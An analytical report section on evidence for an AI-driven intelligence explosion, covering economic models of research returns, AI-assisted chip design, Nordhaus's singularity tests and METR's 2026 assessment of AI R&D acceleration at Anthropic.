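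They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips. They took wages from financial statements where they could and filled the gaps with sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

In their simpler version, σ is 2.58. As computing got much cheaper relative to wages, the companies increased their compute per employee by an even larger factor. This suggests that researchers and compute can easily replace each other, so a shortage of compute would not prevent an explosion.

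The other version counts experiments instead of raw compute. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, each test takes more compute as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu divided research compute by the compute used for training to get the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

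Both versions have serious problems. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but it moved σ from 2.58 to about zero. The simpler version is also sensitive to the data. It gives a σ of 1.49 for the years since 2020, and 0.89, below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently.

The version with near-frontier experiments is based on even weaker evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make their estimate badly wrong.

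### How much small experiments reveal

Which of the two versions is right depends on whether results from small experiments hold in large models. If they do, automated researchers can run enormous numbers of tests that each use little compute; otherwise, they will have to wait for a few tests that each use a lot.

The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments predict results at large scale. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But the transformer's advantage over older designs was much greater in large models, and in Alex Paino's experience at OpenAI, many ideas look good only at small scale.

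More efficient algorithms do not remove the problem in Whitfill and Wu's model, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion. Learning from experiments a thousandth of the full size would not change the condition for an explosion either, unless AI researchers became able to learn from ever smaller ones.

Davidson and Houlden have a good reply to the argument that fixed hardware would slow software progress. Companies' compute has grown, but so have their largest models, so the number of near-frontier experiments they can run has not increased. If those are the experiments that matter, past software progress happened without any increase in their number, and holding hardware fixed would slow software progress less than it seems. Sceptics can answer that larger models also made each new algorithm more valuable, and that this effect would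 stop if hardware stayed fixed.

AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought that they would make progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If compute had a share of two thirds in research, and σ and λ were both 1, the slowdown would be about 78%. The interviews are evidence that compute matters less than companies' spending on it suggests, but the evidence is weak because the researchers were estimating the effect of a cut they had not experienced.

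An experiment could provide better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

### Efficiency and capability

The equation with a single level of software implies that enough copies of a mediocre researcher can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His alternative, from October 2026, separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute).

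A software-only explosion requires AI's capability and efficiency both to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do limit research output. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and people have to do the rest. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how well one task can make up for another, even unlimited AI labour would raise output only about 370-fold. If AI can do only 50% of tasks, the limit is about sixfold. Better capability without better efficiency isn't enough either, because the same chips have to cover more tasks and the number of AI researchers does not grow.

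Tadepalli worked out a separate r for each. Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. He used METR's measurements of the length of task AI can complete, a length that had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributed 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimated that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. This gives an r of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

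For efficiency, r is only 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli divided the growth of efficiency by the growth of staff at AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year, and pooled four sources. Each source on its own would give a different answer:

| Measure of efficiency | Gain per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2× | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7× | 1.15 |
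| Compute needed to train an image-recognition program to a fixed level | 2.5× | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that save the same proportion at any scale | 1.09× | 0.10 |

The last row comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who attributed most of the progress in language models to changes that help more as compute grows. If fixed hardware prevented further gains of that kind, r would be far below 1.

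Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower r in 80% of the simulations. Measuring efficiency better would therefore do most to settle the question.

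The model leaves out experimental compute, which may be the biggest obstacle, and this omission makes an explosion look too likely. It also accounts for the possibility that AI becomes much better than the best people at choosing what to research only as a gain in efficiency, which probably makes an explosion look too unlikely.

### Limits on speed and height

If r is above 1, the equation predicts that software will become infinitely good within a finite time. Hardly anyone expects that, and Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that, even mathematically, this outcome is harder to reach than the usual models imply.

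In those models, every small improvement speeds up research immediately. Real AI systems improve in steps, because a company has to design and train a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year, and progress stays finite however much each round adds. As an invented example, suppose each round takes at least a month and doubles the level of software. Software could then improve at most 4,096-fold in a year, which would be extremely fast, but its growth rate would not keep rising.

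Ord expects an explosion with several phases. AI first progresses at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, generation times shrink and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth may continue at a high but steady rate. It levels off when software approaches a ceiling.

The ceiling might be well below the highest possible intelligence, since an explosion could stop at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Ord also shows that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited range, because r may change beyond that range. Measured values of r above 1 are therefore limited evidence for an explosion.

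Davidson and Houlden built a ceiling into their simulations by letting r fall to zero as software approaches it. They guessed that software could improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16 after full automation. They based part of that range on a comparison with people, assuming that the first fully automated researcher would take about 10^28 operations to train, against roughly 10^24 for everything a human brain computes while learning. The rest is their guess at how far learning could improve on the brain, which they describe as a massive uncertainty.

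They assumed that full automation would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Their simulations gave about a 60% chance of fitting at least three years of ordinary AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in at least ten. Three years of progress means roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which in this case would come from software alone.

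In this model, much of the acceleration comes from the initial jump. Suppose r is 0.8, which means a fizzle, and the jump and the returns to parallel effort take the model's median values. Ignoring the ceiling, software would still double about 19 times in the first year, compared with four times a year at the pace assumed for the recent past. That is nearly five years of software progress in one. AI could therefore cause a large acceleration even with r below 1, but the acceleration would fade.

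### The sceptical case

The strongest reason for doubt is that all estimates of r come from a period when compute grew very quickly. Chan and colleagues accept that r could therefore be lower with fixed hardware than the historical data suggest. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, sceptics whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that a software-only explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency.

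Supporters reply that automated researchers would use compute better than people do. They could find errors before starting an experiment, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and study each result in depth. They could also concentrate on work that needs little compute, such as improving the instructions for existing models or the software around them. Epoch AI observed that AI kept improving during a year when training compute hardly grew, which gives this reply some support, although compute for experiments may have grown then.

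Training time is another obstacle, since training runs can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten them. With a 30-fold gain, for example, a company could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Training time would therefore probably delay an explosion without preventing it, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far runs can be shortened.

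A shortage of data may also limit a software-only explosion. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI can generate its own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. AI research is partly like this, because a program can measure whether a change helped, but progress in biology may have to wait for slow laboratory work. A software-only explosion might therefore produce systems that are far better than people at AI research before they are much better at everything else.

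Chan and colleagues conclude that the existing evidence is consistent with a software-driven explosion. Their survey of the obstacles supports this modest claim. The evidence on compute is mixed, the evidence on tasks that are hard to automate is indirect, and none of it rules out an explosion. Their paper is not an independent check on the earlier work, though, because Eth and Davidson are co-authors.

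### How much r says about timing

An r above 1 would not show that an explosion is near, because the condition applies only after AI has automated the research. As an invented example, suppose someone sees a 40% chance of full automation within ten years. They think the chance that an explosion would follow is 80% if r is above 1 and 30% if it is below. If they consider both equally likely, the chance of an explosion within ten years is 22%. A study that raised their confidence in r > 1 from 50% to 70% would raise this to 26%. Evidence about how soon AI can automate its own research could change the figure much more.

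The answer also affects how much hardware matters. If researchers can substitute for experiments, an explosion could begin on the chips companies already own, and a halt in hardware progress would do little to prevent it. If they cannot, a lasting acceleration would need more compute, and the number of chips in data centres would be one of the most important things to watch.

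## Chips designed and built by AI

If automated researchers run short of compute, AI could still cause an intelligence explosion by designing better chips or building more of them. News of AI doing either is therefore much more relevant than news of a smaller transistor.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three ways AI can help produce better AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories.

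| Loop | What delays each round | Chance that progress speeds up | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about three months) | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and making a stock of new chips (many months) | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Building new factories (years) | 80% | 10^5 |

The percentages are very rough and do not account for obstacles such as regulation and war. They apply to each loop on its own, after AI has taken over all the work in it. The last figure for chip production assumes that the energy comes from Earth rather than from solar panels in space.

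The loops could drive three kinds of explosion. The software loop alone might be enough to drive one. If not, software and chip technology together could drive what Forethought calls an AI-technology explosion, which has an estimated 75% chance of speeding up. A full-stack explosion, which needs all three loops, has an estimated 90% chance of speeding up.

Chip technology gets better odds than software because research on it has produced larger gains. Forethought estimates that each doubling of all hardware research inputs has produced about five doublings of the computing power that a dollar buys. Its central estimate for software is 1.2 doublings. Bloom and colleagues' figures on chip density give a similar result for hardware. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, while density doubled between 18 and 19 times. That is about 4.5 doublings of density for each doubling of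 effort. At the recent density growth rate of 15% a year, and with effort still doubling every decade, the figure would be about 2, which is above the dividing line of 1.

These estimates count researchers, laboratories and test equipment as research inputs. AI would at first supply only the thinking, so the return on its work would be lower. Similarly, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects progress to speed up less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Chip manufacturing is one of those fields.

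Hardware loops also start slowly. Better software can get more out of every chip a company already owns, but a better chip design affects only chips made afterwards. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every seven months, as it recently did. If software becomes twice as efficient, effective compute doubles almost at once. If AI designs a chip that is twice as fast and every factory switches to it immediately, compute triples over the next seven months instead of doubling, which is only 50% more than the old chip would have provided.

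AI will probably automate software research first, because AI companies can watch their own employees work and generate the training data they need. Chip research comes next because its tasks are more varied, and specialists pass much of the knowledge to one another at companies that do not build AI models. Chip production comes last because it also needs capable robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

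Forethought describes several ways this could play out. A software explosion might stop after a roughly thousandfold gain, with hardware later driving slower growth. A much larger software explosion might improve technology so quickly that the delays in the hardware loops shrink before software slows down. If software and chip design are both too weak to sustain an acceleration, growth could start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speed up over many years as robots expand the whole industry.

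Hardware signs are most useful if software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. Otherwise, AI could be far ahead of people before any factory opens sooner than expected.

### Why a loop differs from a smaller device

When people invent a smaller transistor, AI may get better hardware, but the next one takes at least as much human work. In a feedback loop, the better AI helps make the next improvement, so it can come sooner.

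The performance per dollar of AI chips has recently doubled about every 20 months, so three doublings would take 60 months at that pace. If AI did the research and each doubling took 30% less time than the last (an invented figure), three would take about 44 months. Later doublings would keep getting shorter until the time it takes to make a chip became the limit.

Using AI to design chips does not by itself show that such a loop is running. Engineers have relied on design software for decades because nobody can arrange billions of transistors by hand. Vinge had that kind of automation in mind in 1993 when he made it a condition for continued progress. It would be stronger evidence if AI's contribution made the next generation arrive sooner or improve more than it otherwise would.

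### AI in Google's chips

Google has used AI to lay out parts of its own AI chips, the tensor processing units or TPUs. Each block of such a chip contains large components, such as memory units, and a great many small standard cells. Their positions matter because long wires waste time and energy. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a system, later named AlphaChip, that learns to arrange a block by trial and error:

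1. The system places the large components on a grid, one at a time.
2. A conventional program fills in the standard cells.
3. The layout gets a score based on the estimated length of the wires and how crowded they are.
4. The system adjusts itself to get higher scores and tries again. It practises on blocks from earlier chips before it starts on a new one.

The Google team reported that the system took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human engineers, who could take months. People still designed the circuits, divided the chip into blocks and did the other work needed to manufacture it.

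Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the result and found in 2023 that older methods often gave better layouts. One of these was simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and keeps mostly those that improve it. Critics also objected that Google's method had started from positions calculated by commercial software. Google's researchers answered that Kahng's team had not pre-trained the system on earlier blocks and had used much less computing power. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, investigated the criticisms and let the paper stand, with an addendum in 2024.

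Google uses AlphaChip's layouts, although there is a dispute about whether AlphaChip beats other software. Google says AlphaChip laid out 25 blocks of its Trillium TPU, announced in 2024, with wires 6.2% shorter on average than in layouts by Google's engineers. Shorter wires are useful, but they don't make the chip 6.2% faster, because wire length is only one of many things that affect speed. Even a 6.2% speedup would equal less than two months of the usual improvement in performance per dollar.

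In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and automatic tests select the best versions. It found some unnecessary bits in a circuit that TPUs use to multiply matrices. Google's engineers checked that the circuit still worked without them and included the change in a future TPU. Google did not report any gain in the chip's speed, and Google's standard design software independently found the same saving at a later stage.

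AlphaEvolve achieved more through software. It made one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%, and it found a better way to assign jobs to computers, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. These changes worked on machines Google already had, while the circuit could only be used in a new chip. This fits Forethought's expectation that the software loop will start first.

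### Chip design in 2026

AI now does more of the design work. Engineers describe a digital circuit in code, which design tools turn into a layout. AI agents can write this code, run the tools, read the results, correct mistakes and try again. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, people still decide on the architecture, meaning what the chip does and broadly how it works.

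Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA dominate chip design software, and all three improved their AI agents in 2026. Cadence said in June that its agent had reached "Level 5", the top of its own scale, at which AI takes a design from specification to verification with minimal human help. A Cadence director then told Tom's Hardware that this applied to one domain and that most of the technology was at an advanced Level 4 (*The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, 2026). Synopsys also claims Level 5 abilities, on a different scale, but says human engineers must always stay involved. Its new Autopilot platform has seven specialised agents and should become generally available by the end of the year (Downing, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, 2026).

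It is hard to tell how much the agents speed up design, because all the published figures come from vendors or their customers, who measure different things against different baselines. The Chinese company Empyrean, for example, says its agent cut one layout task from four weeks to one. Older programs check every proposal the agents make, which makes the agents more reliable. These checks also make circuit design relatively easy to automate, because an agent quickly finds out whether its circuit works.

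The most ambitious case is Redwood, an AI chip from the startup Architect Labs. According to *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, engineers wrote only a high-level specification. The company's AI system then modelled the chip's performance, designed and tested its circuits, and wrote the software to run on them. In less than two weeks, it had a working version on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. When the engineers changed the specification, a new version was ready within 48 hours.

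Nobody has yet manufactured Redwood as a chip of its own. Its small version was compared with NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a low-power computer, on a language model with 0.6 billion adjustable numbers:

| | Tokens per second | Clock speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Nano on an FPGA, measured | 12.1 | 250 MHz | |
| Jetson Orin Nano, measured | 28 | 1,020 MHz | 2.59 W |
| Redwood Nano as a manufactured chip, projected | 49 | | 1.335 W |

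The working prototype therefore ran at 43% of the NVIDIA computer's speed. The company projects that the manufactured chip would be 1.75 times as fast as the NVIDIA computer and do 3.4 times as much work per watt. The projected speed is almost exactly what the prototype would reach at NVIDIA's clock speed (12.1 × 1,020/250 ≈ 49). The projection will hold only if the memory can also deliver data four times as fast, and memory often limits how fast language models run.

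Architect Labs also ran a language model on Redwood and had it look for ways to improve the chip's operations. The model found several, and the company called the experiment an early form of recursive self-improvement. The experiment is a small example of the chip technology loop, because AI helped improve the hardware it was running on. But one round of small changes to a prototype does not show that later rounds would go faster, and the most capable AI systems run on different chips.

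Redwood is still better evidence about an explosion than IBM's 0.7-nanometre technology, because it shows AI doing several stages of improving AI hardware. If, to use invented figures, such a prototype had a 60% chance of appearing by 2026 with an explosion near and a 40% chance without one, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise a 10% probability of a near explosion to about 14%. Someone who has already taken account of the algorithms that AI found in 2026 should raise their probability by less, since both results come from the same improvement in AI's ability to write and test code.

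Faster design also speeds up the whole process by a smaller factor. Suppose a large chip takes 24 months to design and six to manufacture and test (again, invented figures). If AI makes design ten times as fast, the total falls from 30 months to 8.4, so the whole process is 3.6 times as fast. Even if design were instant, manufacturing and testing would still take six months, so the process could be at most five times as fast.

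### Building the factories

A factory for advanced chips takes years to build. John VerWey, a researcher at Georgetown University, studied factories built between 1990 and 2020 and found that they took an average of 682 days to go from the start of construction to the start of production. In the United States, the average rose from under two years in the 1990s to about two and a half years in the 2010s.

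TSMC's recent projects show how much the time needed to build a chip factory can vary for ordinary reasons. Its first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years, from 2021 until late 2024. Construction of its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, started a year later, but production began at about the same time. Builders in Kumamoto worked around the clock, and the factory makes older and simpler kinds of chips. AI did not cause the difference, so a factory that opens a year early is weak evidence of an intelligence explosion.

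Automation has changed how chip factories run far more than how they are built. Since the industry moved to 300-millimetre wafers around 2000, carriers on overhead tracks have moved wafers between machines, and few people need to work on the factory floor. But a wafer for an advanced chip still spends about three months in the factory, because it goes through many hundreds of steps in sequence. Replacing the remaining workers with robots would not shorten most of those steps.

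New factories also need equipment that is slow to make, such as extreme ultraviolet machines, of which ASML sold 44 in 2024. For the chip production loop to run at full strength, AI and robots would have to build these machines and their parts as well as the factories, and nothing close to that has happened.

Output can grow faster than factories for a while because each chip gets better and AI chips can take over capacity from other products. Once AI chips use most of the advanced capacity, little will be left to take over, and faster growth would have to come from better chips or faster construction.

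In the very long run, production may not have to be slow. Forethought points out that fruit flies, brains included, can double in number within days. This shows that physical systems can copy a kind of computer very quickly, but not that machines could make general-purpose chips as fast.

### Hardware signs of an explosion

The recent pace of each part of the hardware industry is a baseline for judging an acceleration. The thresholds in this table are judgements, and they lie well beyond what ordinary demand and competition have produced so far.

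| Sign | Recent pace | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | Doubles every 20 months | Doubles every 10 months or faster for three years |
| Time to design a large chip | Usually years | Halves at several companies that have not added engineers |
| Time to build an advanced factory | Two to four years | Several factories in production within a year of the start of construction |
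| Computing power of AI chips sold | Grows 2.5-fold a year | Grows more than sixfold a year for three years |

Three years is a long time to wait for a measurement of performance per dollar, but a shorter period could mislead because the measure jumps when a new generation of chips takes over the market. Prices can also fall without technical progress. If a hypothetical chip sold for four times what it costs to make, enough competition could almost quadruple its performance per dollar. Performance per watt is a useful check because price cuts do not affect it.

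Design time needs the condition about engineers because a company can release chips more often by hiring more teams. The new chips should also be at least as complex as the old ones, since a simple chip like Redwood Nano takes less work to design. The best measure would be the hours engineers spend on each design, which companies could publish without revealing the design.

The threshold for chip sales is high because sales already grew sixfold in the boom of 2023, which people produced mostly by redirecting money and existing factories. Three more years of sixfold growth would multiply quarterly sales by more than 200, and redirecting existing factories could hardly achieve that.

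Any of these signs would be much more convincing if it came with evidence that AI had done the work. Suppose performance per dollar doubled every ten months for three years while the number of chip engineers stayed the same. Using invented figures, say the chance of this is 20% if an explosion is near and 1% if not. The likelihood ratio would then be 20, and seeing it would raise the probability of a near explosion from 10% to 69%. Not seeing it would lower the probability only to about 8%, because even a near explosion would usually come from software first.

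None of these thresholds had been crossed by late 2026. The closest is design time. AI agents seem to be saving work there, but most of the evidence is vendors' claims about single tasks.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked whether computers could make economic growth accelerate. He looked across the whole economy for signs of an approaching singularity, which he defined as growth of more than 20% a year.

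The model treats the economy as a combination of labour and capital, including computers and software. In simplified form,

output growth = α × (growth in capital + improvement in capital) + (1 − α) × growth in labour

where α is the share of production that depends on capital. If capital can easily replace labour, and capital keeps getting better, α rises towards 1. Growth then depends less and less on the slow increase in workers. The economy also reinvests part of its output in more capital, so growth speeds up further. In one simulation, capital improves by 10% a year, the number of workers stays constant, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25, meaning that capital replaces labour fairly easily. Growth then becomes explosive after about 70 years. As the blog post *Failed Singularity Model* notes, this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes.

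An early version of the paper compared six predictions with American data up to about 2015. Recent statistics are enough to update four of those comparisons, at least roughly.

| Prediction | Result on older data | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Unclear | No update |
| Productivity growth rises | Failed | Faster than in 2007–19, slower than in 2000–07 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Passed | Rising faster |
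| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Failed | Ratio almost flat |
| Computers, software and research make up more of all capital | Passed | Mixed, up to 2024 |
| Official figures hide rapid growth in productivity | Failed | No update |

Total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, grew by 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.6% between 2007 and 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). But growth slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, and the 2019 to 2025 average is below the 1.3% a year that the Bureau's *Table A. Productivity, output, and inputs* gives for 2000 to 2007. Output per hour shows the same pattern, having grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, as The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.7%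 from 2000 to 2007. Productivity growth has recovered somewhat, but it is not accelerating in the way the model predicts.

The capital test also still fails. Output per unit of capital fell by 0.1% in 2025, after rising in the two years before, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), so capital is growing at about the same rate as output. This is only a rough update, because Nordhaus measured the stock of capital and the newer figures measure the services that capital provides.

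Capital input grew 2.7% in 2024, and software, research and other intellectual property contributed 1.6 percentage points of that growth. In 2019 they contributed 1.4 points of 3.0% growth. This increase agrees with the prediction, but the contribution of computers and similar equipment fell in both 2023 and 2024, to 0.3 points. These figures end before much of the recent spending on data centres.

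Labour's share of income has changed the most. Workers in the nonfarm business sector received 53.0% of its output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. The share was 57.7% in early 2020, according to CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* (2026). On a different measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of all income in the economy, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026).

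In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. Extending the trend in the older data put that date around 2100. Capital's share is now 47%, if it includes everything that does not go to labour. The date depends heavily on which trend is extended:

| Period | Fall in labour's share per year | Year in which capital's share reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|
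| Since late 1960 | 0.20 points | about 2190 |
| Nordhaus's trend since 2000 | 0.47 points | about 2097 |
| Since early 2020 | 0.72 points | about 2072 |

The first row uses labour's 66.2% share in late 1960, from Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. The last row probably exaggerates the trend, because early 2020 was a high point for labour's share, which had mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010.

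AI may have little to do with the fall. Economists also blame weaker unions and changes in tax law, and the decline began long before AI could replace many workers. The AI boom can raise capital's share simply by making technology companies very profitable. The pay data are also inconclusive. Real hourly pay rose 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, less than half as fast as productivity, but in Nordhaus's model wages would not start growing explosively until a later stage.

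These tests are better at detecting an economic singularity than an intelligence explosion. In Nordhaus's model, machines must replace labour across the economy, but an intelligence explosion could begin with AI research at a few companies that make up a tiny part of national output. Ordinary productivity figures are therefore almost as likely if an explosion is near as if it isn't. The figures are also published late. The government's first estimate of total factor productivity for 2025 came out in March 2026, so if AI made several years' worth of progress in 2027, the figure for that year would come out in the spring of 2028.

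## What AI companies measured in 2026

AI companies can notice AI progress speeding up long before it appears in economic statistics, because they know how good their unreleased models are, how much compute each one took and how much of the work AI did. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published some of these figures, and Anthropic let an outside evaluator see many more.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

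From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, studied Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal, so a program or a language model can grade the result. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

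The main measurement uses an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index to compare how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. Their scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Part of this result depends on models that outsiders cannot use. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can see a single jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise no change of pace. METR also had scores for three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5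 model.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make the comparison misleading.

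METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and the interviews were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. But other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI sped up research mostly as an assistant. It could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw signs that it might soon.

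Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, where users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace. In May METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, citing its small sample and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

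The estimate could also be wrong in ways that a poll would not fix. The index is weighted towards work that is easy to check, and Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that even public models' abilities in AI research are getting harder to measure.

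### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This evidence would help show whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. METR could state only its conclusion that it saw no major limit on progress in the next 12 months from algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

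Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That reason is sensible, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

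Anthropic's earlier public statement understated its speed-up from AI, though the company might seem to have had a motive to exaggerate it because it was about to sell shares to the public. The statement, made in August, described the speed-up as large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

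Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which a company can meet by observing a speed-up or by expecting one. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic agreed on 10 November in an amended filing for its share sale, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. This forecast deserves some weight because the people who made it can see the missing evidence, but it adds no new measurement.

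### How much work AI does at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research work Claude does with only high-level supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, and a straight line through the two figures reaches 100% in November 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extended Anthropic's graph in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and similarly got late 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. But AI usually takes over the easiest work first, and the last few per cent may include choosing what to research, so the rise could slow well before it reaches 100%. It could also speed up if AI improves faster as it takes over more of the work.

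OpenAI measures how often its agents finish a task without help. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that between March and October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table also includes figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

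| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, which may explain how this claim fits with a success rate of 35% on tasks of less than a day. Researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

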